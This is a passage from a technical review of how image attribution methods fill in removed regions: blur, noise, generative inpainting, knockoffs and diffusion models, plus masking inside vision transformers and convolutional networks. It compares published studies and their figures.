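| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Inpainting | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Agarwal and Nguyen say that photographs with the object blurred or greyed out remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones. Their figures support this for blur, but greyed-out photographs are only about 1.5 times as recognisable. The bird's shape stays visible with blur, grey and noise.

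A network can sometimes guess the species from the surroundings, which remain even after a perfect removal, so the percentages don't simply rank the fills by how much they remove. If the 8.9% for inpainting is a fair estimate of what the surroundings reveal, the 4.4% for noise suggests that noise also interferes with evidence outside the outline.

Blurring the whole picture also leaves much of its content recognizable. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 correctly classified photographs with σ = 10, and the network still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what their fully blurred images showed.

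When Jain and colleagues used blur in their tests of missingness bias, the ResNet's predictions shifted less than with a fixed colour, but the bias didn't disappear. The smaller shift is weak evidence that blur is more neutral, because the predictions would also shift less if blur removed less information.

### A blurred spot mistaken for the target

Researchers also use blur to explain agents, programs that learn by trial and error which action to take. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that a grey square adds unwanted colour and edges to a video-game frame. They replaced it with a local blur,

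I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the 80×80 frame, A is a copy blurred with σ = 3, and M is a mask that fades smoothly from 1 at the chosen pixel towards 0 around it. They centred the mask on every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16×16 = 256 runs per frame, and measured how much the agent's raw action scores changed.

Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as adding "spatial uncertainty". In Pong, it spreads out the ball's pixels, so the agent has less precise information about where the ball is. This works well for small, bright objects, since a ball two pixels wide would keep only about 7% of its contrast at the centre. But the blur leaves an empty black area unchanged, so it can't show whether the agent relies on that area being empty. The local blur is still in use, for example in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025),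 which measures its effect on a layer inside the network.

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues tested blur-based attribution on agents trained to reach a target with a simulated robot arm using camera images. Some agents sometimes confused the blurred spot with the target. A high score could then mean that the blur had created a false target rather than hidden something the agent needed. The researchers saw this as a failing of the attribution method, not necessarily of the agents.

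Dai and colleagues therefore averaged the frames from many test runs and used the result as the fill. At each position, they replaced a circle of radius 5 pixels with the same part of the average image. In the examples they show, the new maps have fewer artefacts.

An average image suits this task because the target appears in many places within a similar view. One test used 80 target positions. If the target covered a given pixel in 2 of 80 equally weighted frames, it would contribute only 2.5% of that pixel's average, and the rest would come mostly from the table. With photographs of unrelated scenes, the average is close to a uniform colour, so filling with it is much like filling with the dataset mean.

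Dai and colleagues average the fills and run the model once on the resulting image. This differs from the marginal expectation, which averages the model's outputs over many fills. The two give the same result for a linear model but generally not for a deep network.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, take a more favourable view of blur, which they use to explain classifiers of photographs, retinal images and sounds. They argue that their perturbations are free of artefacts because they satisfy the axioms of scale space, a mathematical theory of smoothing. Increasing the Gaussian blur of a whole image never makes a bright peak brighter or a dark dip darker. But blurring only one spot creates a contrast between that spot and its sharp surroundings. The axioms also apply only to the image, so they don't predict how a network trained mostly on sharp images will respond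 to blur.

Blurring the edge of the mask is different from blurring the content. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) uses Gaussian blur to soften the mask edges in a variant of RISE. Soft edges help regardless of the fill, but the fill can still mislead the network.

A map made with blur may also fail to show how a model responds to other kinds of removal. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, started with fully covered frames and uncovered the pixels in order of their attribution. A good map should restore the agent's output quickly and so score high. In Pac-Man, when the cover was black, maps made with black squares scored 3.08 for the agent's estimate of future reward, maps made with blur scored 0.66, and random maps scored 0.53. When the cover was noise, the blur maps scored 0.75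 and the black-square maps 0.54, both lower than the random maps at 0.85.

Huber and colleagues conclude that these maps show only how sensitive an agent is to a particular kind of perturbation. The two methods differ in more than their fill, because the blur method counts changes in the scores of all actions, while the black-square method tracks only the chosen action's score. But when the black-square method used grey squares instead, its maps also did much better under noise and much worse under black, which supports their conclusion.

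### Replacing content with noise

A noise fill can replace each pixel in a region with a random value. Unlike blur, this removes the shading as well as the fine detail. But it leaves a fine speckle, unlike most photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. When Jain and colleagues used a random colour for each pixel, the ResNet's predictions shifted much as they did with a black fill.

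Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, show how this texture can reverse the ranking of two regions. A network gave a photograph of a bird a probability of 0.44 for "ptarmigan". The probability fell to 0.19 when they replaced part of the bird with values drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and to 0.16 when they replaced part of the background instead, so the background would score higher than the bird. They attribute the second drop to the image being off-distribution.

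Noise also gives a different result on every draw, so researchers need to average over several draws. The method that Yi and colleagues criticise uses ten per region. If single results had a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of ten would have a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the gap between 0.19 and 0.16. Using 100 draws would reduce the standard error to 0.01, but a map with 169 patch positions would then take 16,900 runs. Averaging reduces only this variation between draws. Every draw contains speckle, so the network's typical response to speckle remains in the score.

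For a linear model, averaging the scores from noise fills gives the same result as a flat fill in the noise's average colour, but takes many more runs. In a deep network, any difference between the two comes from the network's nonlinear response, including its response to the noise's speckled texture.

Sturmfels and colleagues recommend averaging over random reference images because a single one may match a pixel by chance and hide its importance. Averaging solves this, but for a linear model, a pixel whose value equals the noise's average still gets a score of zero.

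### When noise measures sensitivity

A researcher can add noise to the content instead of replacing it, but much of the content may then survive. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 obscures most single-pixel details, but a network that averages over a 16×16 block reduces the noise to 0.3/16, or about 0.02, so a block that is 0.1 brighter than its surroundings still stands out.

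Small amounts of added noise answer a different question from removal. If g_i is the gradient for pixel i, meaning how steeply the output changes with that pixel, and ε_i is the noise added to it, then

f(x + ε) − f(x) ≈ Σ g_iε_i.

If the noise is independent for each pixel and averages zero, positive and negative changes in the output nearly cancel on average. The average squared change is about s²Σg_i², where s is the standard deviation of the noise, g_i is the gradient of the output with respect to pixel i, and the sum runs over the pixels in the region. This measures local sensitivity, or how strongly the output responds to small changes in those pixels.

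A classifier's score can be insensitive to small changes in the most important part of a picture. For example, a classifier might return 1 for "dog" as long as the head keeps at least half its contrast, and 0 otherwise. Adding a little noise to a clear photograph would then leave the score at 1, even though removing the head would drop it to 0.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction with a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero removes w_ix_i, its weight times its value, from the output. Adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by w_i/2 on average, whatever the pixel contains. The noise test therefore reflects only the weights, as a gradient map does.

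SmoothGrad is designed to measure sensitivity. It adds Gaussian noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients, which makes the map less noisy. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses 20 copies with a standard deviation of 0.1. Sturmfels and colleagues show that integrated gradients becomes very similar to SmoothGrad when its reference images are noisy copies of the input. As the noise gets stronger, the content disappears and the test gradually moves from measuring sensitivity towards measuring the effect of removing the content. Studies should therefore report how strong the noise was and whether it replaced the content or was added to it.

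However, Picard and colleagues found that fills removing more information generally moved the image further from the training data. They compared fills that included noise, flat colours and local averages, measuring how much each fill weakened the network's outputs and how far it moved the image from the nearest training image, as represented inside the network. None of these fills did well on both measures.

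### When to use blur, and how wide to make it

Blur is the right choice when the question is about fine detail, such as whether a network recognises a cat by the texture of its fur or by its overall shape and colour. In a retinal image, a suitable blur can remove tiny dark spots but keep the broad pattern of brightness. The score then measures the contribution of detail below a certain size, not of the whole region. A Gaussian blur halves the contrast of patterns with a period of about 5.3σ, or 53 pixels for σ = 10, and reduces the contrast of finer patterns more.

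The right width is seldom obvious, so it is best to test several:

1. Blur the whole image with, for example, σ = 5, 10, 20 and 40, and record the class score each time. If the score stays high, that width hasn't removed the evidence for the class.
2. Make a map for each width, using the same regions and the same soft or hard edges.
3. For each region, compare the scores at successive widths. The change shows the effect of removing detail that the narrower blur had left.
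4. Test smooth regions with a different kind of fill, because they can score near zero at every width even if the model uses them.

Suppose that blurring a tiger's flank lowers the score by 0.05 at σ = 5, by 0.40 at σ = 10 and by 0.42 at σ = 20. Most of the drop appears between σ = 5 and σ = 10, which halve the contrast of patterns with periods of about 27 and 53 pixels respectively. This suggests that the network relies on stripes of roughly that size, though part of the drop could also be a response to the blur itself.

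Attribution maps can change a lot with the blur radius. *SAM* (2020) found that the learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi were highly sensitive to it for an ordinary ResNet, but much more stable for a version trained to be robust. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) tested RISE with several fills, including blurred copies of the image, and found that the maps depended heavily on which fill was used.

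Agreement across blur widths is reassuring only for regions with enough detail to blur. Checking a blur-based map by blurring its highest-scoring pixels doesn't solve this, because the check has the same bias towards fine detail. Sturmfels and colleagues used a blur width of σ = 20 both for a reference image and for such a check, and the blur-based maps did especially well. They call the width somewhat arbitrary and recommend comparing many widths and other fills.

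## Filling with plausible image content

A fill can also be new content that fits the rest of the picture, such as more grass in a gap in a lawn. A generative model, trained on many images to produce similar ones, supplies the missing pixels. This is a conditional fill, because it depends on what remains visible. If it works, the completed picture looks like the classifier's training data, without the flat squares, blurred patches or speckle that other fills leave.

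### Averaging over several draws

More than one kind of content usually fits a gap. If a dog stood there, the fill might be grass, a hedge or a different dog. The classifier's score on the incomplete picture is therefore an average over the possible fills, the conditional expectation defined earlier. A researcher can estimate it by sampling:

1. Choose a region and hide its pixels from the generative model.
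2. Draw a fill from the model, given the rest of the picture.
3. Run the classifier on the completed picture and record the class probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new draws, and average the probabilities.
5. Subtract the average from the probability for the original picture, or compare the two as log-odds.

If the probabilities vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 10 draws has a standard error of 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. Two regions' scores would have to differ by about 0.27, twice the standard error of their difference, for their ranking to be reliable.

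### Sampling small patches

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made this practical for photographs by modelling only small patches. They assumed that a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in the picture. For each 10×10 patch, they took the 14×14 block around it and drew the inner pixels w from a Gaussian distribution, given the 96 border pixels r. That distribution has

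mean μ_w + Σ_wr Σ_rr⁻¹ (x_r − μ_r) and covariance Σ_ww − Σ_wr Σ_rr⁻¹ Σ_rw,

where μ stands for average pixel values and Σ for the covariances between pixels.

The mean continues the colours of the border into the patch. The covariance doesn't contain x_r, so the fill varies as much in a clear sky as in long grass. This helps to explain the misleading result that Yi and colleagues obtained with this fill for the ptarmigan photograph.

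A 224×224 image has 215×215 = 46,225 overlapping 10×10 patches, so sampling ten replacements for each takes more than 460,000 runs of the network. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. They saw no significant difference with more than ten samples per patch, probably because most pixels lie in 100 patches, so their scores already average 1,000 samples.

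They also tried marginal fills, copied from the same position in other images. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object, while the marginal maps gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, as in a picture of a saxophone. With conditional fills, a patch scores high only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings.

The assumption that position doesn't matter suits photographs better than brain scans, in which the same structure always lies in about the same place. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore also conditioned on location in the brain for scans of people with and without HIV. This made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

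Yi and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a neural network that samples an 8×8 patch given the 24×24 block around it. With this fill, replacing the background of the ptarmigan photograph barely changed the classifier's output. However, a network given only 24×24 pixels can continue a texture but is unlikely to complete an object.

### Generating larger regions

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combined a search for the best mask with a network that fills regions of any shape using the whole visible picture. Each pixel starts with a one-half probability of being replaced. The program draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, measures the log-odds of the class and adjusts the probabilities to improve the result. The final probabilities form the attribution map, which takes about a minute per image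 to compute.

Yi and colleagues point out that this network always produces the same fill for the same mask, so the method averages only over masks, not over the possible contents of the masked region.

Chang and colleagues compared six fills on 1,971 photographs, measuring how much of each attribution map lay outside a hand-drawn box around the object. Maps made with their strongest inpainter had the least outside the box, ahead of mean colour, blur and noise. This is reasonable evidence of fewer artefacts, but it assumes that the classifier uses only the object. In one of their examples, the map for a tench (a freshwater fish) also highlights the net around it, which they take to be information the classifier really uses.

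Another test removed randomly chosen pixels from 1,000 images. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with generated fills than with the simpler ones. This is desirable when the missing pixels are chosen at random, because the fill recovers what the rest of the picture implies, but it is a problem when the goal is to measure how important the missing pixels were.

### An inpainter inside older methods

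In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen used the inpainter DeepFill to fill the removed regions in sliding-patch occlusion, LIME and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks, and left the rest of each method unchanged. The simplest comparison used a 53×53 patch on 1,000 photographs. When the patch lay outside the box around the object, a grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average and an inpainted one by 0.04. The more realistic fill therefore removed more than half of the apparent effect of covering the background.

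The inpainter also reduced the bias that Jain and colleagues had found with black patches. The classifier assigned about 20.5% of LIME's greyed-out test images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With inpainted fills, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

The maps improved less than the test images did. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the high-scoring area of each map and counted an error if that box overlapped too little with the human-drawn one. Inpainting lowered the error rate from 41.9% to 39.0% for sliding patches, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME, and from 24.4% to 24.0% for the learned masks. The 39.0% for sliding patches is no better than the error rate from using the whole picture as the box.

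Agarwal and Nguyen also disagreed with Chang and colleagues about which mask to search for. Chang and colleagues preferred the preservation mask, which keeps as few original pixels as possible. They argued that with a deletion mask, the fill itself can too easily lower the score, because raising any of the 999 other classes is enough. Agarwal and Nguyen found that with a preservation mask, the inpainter has to generate a background from the object alone. On photographs of birds, DeepFill produced backgrounds containing feathers and beaks. An inpainter trained to fill holes in a scene works best when most of the scene remains, which favours the deletion mask.

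### The zebra's flank

In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's pictures, covering a square of a freight car with grey lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. When the inpainter filled the same square, it completed the car.

A hypothetical classifier makes the consequence clear. It recognises zebras only by the stripes on the flank, and returns a = 0.98 if the flank is striped and b = 0.05 if it isn't. A researcher hides the flank and leaves the head, neck and legs visible. The inpainter has learned that an animal with a striped neck has a striped flank, and paints stripes with probability q = 0.95. The flank's score is

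a − [q·a + (1 − q)·b] = (1 − q)(a − b) = 0.05 × 0.93 ≈ 0.05.

The flank scores almost zero even though it is the only thing the classifier uses. With ten draws, there is a 60% chance that all of them are striped and the score is exactly zero.

The formula contains both of Zintgraf's conditions, since a − b measures how much the content matters to the classifier and 1 − q measures how hard that content is to predict. A near-zero score can come from either factor, and the score alone doesn't show which. A better inpainter makes this ambiguity worse because q approaches 1 as the inpainter learns more about zebras. Zintgraf and colleagues foresaw that better generative models would further reduce the scores of predictable pixels, and considered this an improvement.

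### Whether redundancy is a flaw

They had a point, because the low score correctly shows that the flank adds almost nothing for someone who has already seen the rest of the zebra. Chen and colleagues would call this score true to the data, and an ecologist could use it to learn which parts of an animal a photograph has to show. But the present classifier may not work on photographs without flanks. It did well because the inpainter had painted in a flank, so the ecologist would have to run the inpainter first or train a new classifier.

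The low score is a serious problem for someone checking what a classifier relies on. Suppose that every photograph of a horse in a dataset has the same photographer's name in the corner, that no other photograph has it, and that the classifier uses only the name. If the name is removed, an inpainter trained on this dataset restores it because the rest of the photograph contains a horse, so the name scores zero. If the horse is removed instead, the name stays and the prediction doesn't change, so the horse scores zero too. The map is blank, although the classifier has the kind of fault that such maps are made to find. Covering the name with a grey patch would reveal the fault, because the prediction would change.

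The conditional score is therefore poor at finding shortcuts that usually appear with the real object. It is more useful for checking a high score obtained with another fill. If a region scores high with a grey fill but near zero with inpainting, inspecting the inpainted images can help explain the difference. If the inpainting restored the original content, the test never removed it, and the high score may be genuine. If the inpainting produced something different and realistic, the grey patch itself is the more likely cause of the high score.

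### Knockoffs

In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) tried to fill removed regions realistically without restoring what had been removed. They used knockoffs, a statistical tool for deciding which variables help to predict an outcome. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a set of features. Swapping any of the features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged, and the copies must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the originals contain. Within these limits, the copies should be as weakly correlated with the originals as possible.

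The first property means that a picture with some pixels swapped for their knockoffs still looks like a real one. It also limits how far a knockoff can differ from the original. If the rest of the picture fully determines a pixel, only the original value gives a realistic picture, so the knockoff must equal it. When two features are always equal, as in Janzing's example, each one's knockoff is identical to the original. Knockoffs can therefore help with partial redundancy, but no fill that keeps the picture realistic can remove content that the rest of the picture fully determines.

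Popescu and colleagues tested knockoffs on handwritten digits, using Chang's mask search. With an ordinary generative fill, the search tended to mark a few key pixels, while with knockoffs it marked whole strokes that would turn one digit into another, such as those that separate a 3 from an 8. Knockoffs gave clearly more compact preservation maps for 0, 3 and 8, but the ordinary fill did better on several other digits. The method failed when a digit's knockoff was another example of the same digit, which is another case of the restored-object problem.

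### Diffusion models and harbour seals

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. For inpainting, they also receive the visible part of the picture and usually a text prompt. Different starting noise gives a different fill, so running the model several times can produce the samples needed for averaging.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used inpainting to study a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. The detector found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40 in 44 of 76 test images. The researchers outlined the seals with Segment Anything and used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to fill the outlines with ice or water. In 36 of the 44 images (82%), the detector then found no seal.

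The average confidence fell from 0.696 to 0.108. The paper gives 0.108 as the average for the eight images that still had a detection, but that is below the detector's threshold, so it must be the average over all 44 images, with the other 36 counted as zero. The eight would then have averaged about 0.59, which is fairly high. The inpainter may have restored a seal in those images, or the detector may have mistaken the new ice for one.

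In a second test, the researchers kept the seals and replaced the surroundings with 15 other scenes, including a desert and an office. Only 42 of the 660 pictures (6.4%) lost all their detections. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the detector responds to the animals more than to the ice. The 6.4% may be too low, because the detector sometimes mistook clouds or studio equipment for seals, and a picture in which it missed the seal but reported a cloud still counted as having a detection.

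The third test, replacing seals with boats, was less successful. Stable Diffusion painted a plausible boat in only 20 of 44 attempts, and the detector classified half of those boats as seals. In one case, the detector found nothing in one fill but reported a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in a nearly identical one. Since the threshold was 0.40, the two scores may have been close. The study used one fixed random seed, so we can't tell how often a different seed would have changed the outcome. It also gives no results for seals that were greyed out or blurred, which would have shown how much the realistic fill improved the test.

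### Enlarging the mask

An inpainter can restore an object from the few pixels a mask misses. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), LIME's superpixels covered three rose hips but missed some pixels at their edges, and the inpainter LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from those pixels. When the researchers enlarged the mask by 8 pixels on every side, LaMa painted background instead and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

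Their method, LILI, modifies LIME by using LaMa to fill the removed superpixels and adding an adjustable margin around each one. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, LILI ranked the plaster first, but LIME did not with any of eight replacement colours. The table compares LILI with ordinary LIME, which fills each superpixel with its own mean colour, and with Agarwal and Nguyen's version. The classifier was InceptionV3.

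| | LIME | LIME with DeepFill | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of test images from real ones (lower is closer) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric, best margin (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.744 | −1.816 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per image | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

The first row compares the features a network extracts from 10,000 real photographs with those it extracts from 50,000 altered ones. It shows that LILI's images are realistic, but it doesn't measure whether the content is gone, because an inpainter that restored every object perfectly would score best.

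The saliency metric is more informative, because it doesn't need a fill. The researchers cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the high-scoring area, enlarge it and run the classifier on it. The metric is the logarithm of the rectangle's share of the image, with shares below 5% counted as 5%, minus the logarithm of the class probability. A small rectangle that the classifier recognises gives a low value, which is better. LILI did best with a margin of 3 pixels, but it scored −1.766 even with no margin, so most of the improvement over LIME came from LaMa. With 8 pixels, the margin that removed the rose hips, it scored −1.692. The test used only 100 images, and the differences between methods are small compared with those between images.

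Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why LILI's maps vary more than LIME's. First, LIME always fills a hidden superpixel with the same colour, while LaMa's fill depends partly on which other superpixels are hidden. Second, the margins overlap neighbouring superpixels, so hiding one superpixel also alters part of its neighbours. A margin of 8 pixels nearly doubles the area of a 40×40-pixel region.

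In contrast, Agarwal and Nguyen had found that DeepFill made LIME more consistent on average, though not for most birds and medium-sized objects. Their LIME filled hidden regions with grey, which often pushed the probability close to zero regardless of which regions were hidden. The newer study used mean colours, which keep a coarse copy of the picture. This may be why its LIME maps are so stable.

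### Fills that add new evidence

An inpainter may remove an object and paint something else in its place. If it replaces a zebra with a horse, the probability of "zebra" falls partly because the zebra is gone and partly because the horse raises the probability of "horse". The score then includes the effect of what the fill added, as it can with a grey square, but the realistic picture makes this harder to notice.

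A classifier can base part of its decision on generated content, even when that content is only background. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) describes classifiers that identify the style of broken pieces of wall painting. In one version, an inpainter fills the empty area around the piece. That area received 28% of the positive attribution, which was less than the painted piece received but more than the area's share of about 10% in the two versions without inpainting.

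The content an inpainter adds depends on its training. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses inpainting to grade attribution maps, Stable Diffusion fails to capture some of ImageNet's more specific classes. If an inpainter's training data included few images of a bird species, it may replace a missing wing with one from a more common species. The classifier's probability for the rare species will then fall, even if a real wing of that species would have left it unchanged.

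In medical images, if the visible part of a tumour implies the rest, an accurate conditional model will restore the part that was removed. An inpainter that produces healthy tissue avoids this, but its output no longer reflects what is likely in this patient. The test then shows what the classifier would predict if this tissue were healthy, which may well be what a doctor wants to know.

*Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) tested such a fill on mammograms. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, was 0.89 on the original images, 0.88 when the inpainter replaced tissue in healthy cases and 0.83 when it replaced the masses in diseased ones. The small first drop shows that the fill itself did little harm. Replacing the masses lowered the AUC more, but it stayed far above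 0.5, the value for guessing, so either the classifier also used signs outside the masses or the fill left traces of the masses. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to chest X-rays, using inpainting to avoid the anatomically implausible patterns that noise and blur create.

### What realistic fills cost

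An inpainter is a second network that must run for every altered image. DeepFill takes about 0.2 seconds per fill. Agarwal and Nguyen's sliding patch had 4,356 positions (66×66), so inpainting alone would take about 15 minutes per original image.

Diffusion models are slower because they run the network once for every denoising step. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues needed 3 to 4.5 seconds per picture, depending on how they made the masks. At 3 seconds per fill, a map with 169 positions and ten draws at each would take about 85 minutes. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend such tests for selected cases, such as investigating failures, not for routine use. Newer models are faster. *OSOR* (2026), for example, removes objects in a single denoising step.

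### What prompts, masks and more draws can repair

Prompting a diffusion model to paint background often fails to stop it from restoring a removed object. In *CLIPAway*, Ekin, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) show diffusion models replacing a person on a surfboard with another person, and an aeroplane at an airfield with another aeroplane. They removed objects from photographs and used a second network, CLIP, to label the area where each object had been. The most likely label changed in only 70% of cases with Stable Diffusion and 78% with LaMa. The prompt "background" made no difference to the diffusion models' results, perhaps because the background of an airfield can include aeroplanes.

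Their own method raised Stable Diffusion's 70% to 85%. It describes the background and the object as two vectors, e_b and e_f, and steers the inpainter with

e_b − [(e_b · e_f)/|e_f|²] e_f,

which is the background vector without the part that points towards the object. To compute e_f, the method has to look at the object. The fill therefore depends on the removed content, which breaks the requirement of Covert and colleagues that a score on an incomplete picture should ignore the removed values. As with healthy tissue in a mammogram, the test no longer measures what the rest of the picture implies. It measures what happens when this particular object is absent, and a study that uses it should say so.

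A prompt can also specify the replacement. Painting the zebra's flank plain brown would measure a − b without the factor 1 − q, and would show that the classifier depends on the stripes. But a zebra with a brown flank is unlike the training photographs, and, as the boats in the seal study show, models often fail to paint what the prompt specifies.

Larger masks remove leftover edges and can remove other clues too. *OSOR* reports that one recent method erases objects but leaves their shadows and reflections, which lie outside the mask. A mask that covers them leaves fewer clues for both the inpainter and the classifier. Covering all the zebra's stripes at once also lowers q, although the score then applies to the whole animal rather than the flank. Beyond a certain size, a mask lets the inpainter invent new content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* stopped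 at half the image because Stable Diffusion often added another object when masks were larger. LIME and RISE routinely hide about half of each image, so they work close to this limit.

More draws reduce the sampling error and show how varied the fills are, but they can't correct the inpainter that produces them. For the zebra, a thousand draws would give a precise estimate of 0.05. If an inpainter always produces the same fill, repeating the draw adds nothing. To find out how much a map depends on the inpainter's training, a researcher can repeat the test with an inpainter trained on different images and compare the two maps.

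## Adapting the model to missing regions

The fills described so far change the image but not the classifier. Other methods change how the classifier handles a missing region. Some keep the region's pixels out of the network's internal calculations, some train the network on images with missing regions, and some correct its outputs afterwards.

The resulting map describes the adapted model, so the researcher has to decide whether that is still the model they want to explain. They can first check whether it meets Covert and colleagues' two conditions, which are that it ignores the removed values and matches the original model when nothing is missing. But two adapted models can meet both conditions and still treat incomplete pictures very differently, so what the adaptation changed also matters.

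### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. With 16×16-pixel patches, a 224×224 image gives 14×14 = 196 tokens. In each layer, token i collects information from all the tokens through attention, which computes

Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

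Here v_j is the information from token j, and s_ij is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. The formula works with any number of tokens. Token dropping deletes the tokens of the removed patches after the network has encoded their positions but before the first layer. The sums then run over the remaining tokens, the weights a_ij still add up to one, and each remaining patch keeps its original position. A convolutional network can't do this, because it slides its filters over a complete grid.

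The removed pixels never enter the network, so nobody has to choose a fill colour. When Jain and colleagues compared LIME maps across eight fill colours, the transformer's maps agreed perfectly. This agreement follows from the method, so it isn't evidence that the maps were right.

Better evidence comes from their comparison of ViT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with 26 million. Unlike the ResNet, ViT-S kept its original prediction for most images even when large parts were missing. With half the patches missing, its predictions were still spread almost evenly over the classes. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

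Some of this stability comes from the transformer itself. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) cites earlier work in which transformers maintained up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of each image blacked out.

Results on medical images are less favourable. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* modified a vision transformer to exclude masked patches from attention, which has much the same effect as dropping them. Compared with black patches, this raised the missingness bias on brain scans from 0.118 to 0.140 and lowered it on chest X-rays only from 0.170 to 0.150. Some of the remaining shift may be justified, because the masks sometimes hide the disease. The network had also never been trained on images with missing patches, so a shortened token sequence can be off-distribution even without any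 fill.

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) argue that an image with a dropped token stays within the model's natural input space. This is plausible for their test, which drops one token out of 196 at a time, but less so for LIME, which removes about half. They use the test to find cues, such as watermarks, that accompany a class without being part of the object. For each image, they draw a box around the object and divide the largest fall in probability from dropping a token outside the box by the largest fall from dropping one inside it. If dropping a watermark token lowers the probability by 0.30 and the largest fall inside the box is 0.10, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on something outside the object.

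They found that networks with the same architecture but different training relied on such cues to different degrees. The test can miss evidence that several patches share, because each token covers only 0.5% of the image. They also report a ratio of average falls, which is harder to interpret because negative falls can bring the average inside the box close to zero and make the ratio very large.

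Token dropping can remove only whole patches, so it can't follow the outline of a superpixel. The positions of the remaining tokens also reveal the shape of the mask, although Balasubramanian and Feizi expect token dropping to make a transformer completely insensitive to that shape. If the patches covering a dog are dropped, the network can still use the dog-shaped gap as evidence, at a resolution of 16 pixels.

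### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a similar method for convolutional networks, which they call layer masking. The mask passes through the network alongside the image, and each convolutional or pooling layer works as follows:

1. Set the masked cells to zero.
2. Fill a rim just inside the masked area with averages of the neighbouring visible cells, working inwards until the rim is as wide as the layer's filter.
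3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask. An output cell counts as visible if its filter window contained at least one visible cell.

Near the end, most such networks average each feature over the whole grid. Layer masking averages only over the visible cells, so a large gap doesn't dilute the features.

The rim prevents artificial edges. When Balasubramanian and Feizi left the masked cells at zero, the network's activations showed a bright line along the top of the mask. The rim is still a fill, but it is thin and uses only visible values. The masked area also shrinks from layer to layer. In a plain stack of layers with 3×3 filters, it loses one cell on each side per layer, so a small masked area soon disappears.

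With this method, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet without retraining when half of the 16×16 patches were missing. The table shows its average accuracy as the missing share of the image rises from 0% to 100%.

| Method of removal | Random patches first | Most salient patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

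Removing the most salient patches first should do more damage than removing random ones. With black and grey patches, the random order did more damage, because scattered squares resemble a maze or a crossword, while the salient patches usually form one connected area. With layer masking, removing the salient patches first did more damage, which is good evidence that layer masking removed much of the effect of the fill. The benefit was smaller for larger, irregular regions. With one type of superpixel, layer masking's advantage over grey in the random order shrank from 0.34 to 0.09.

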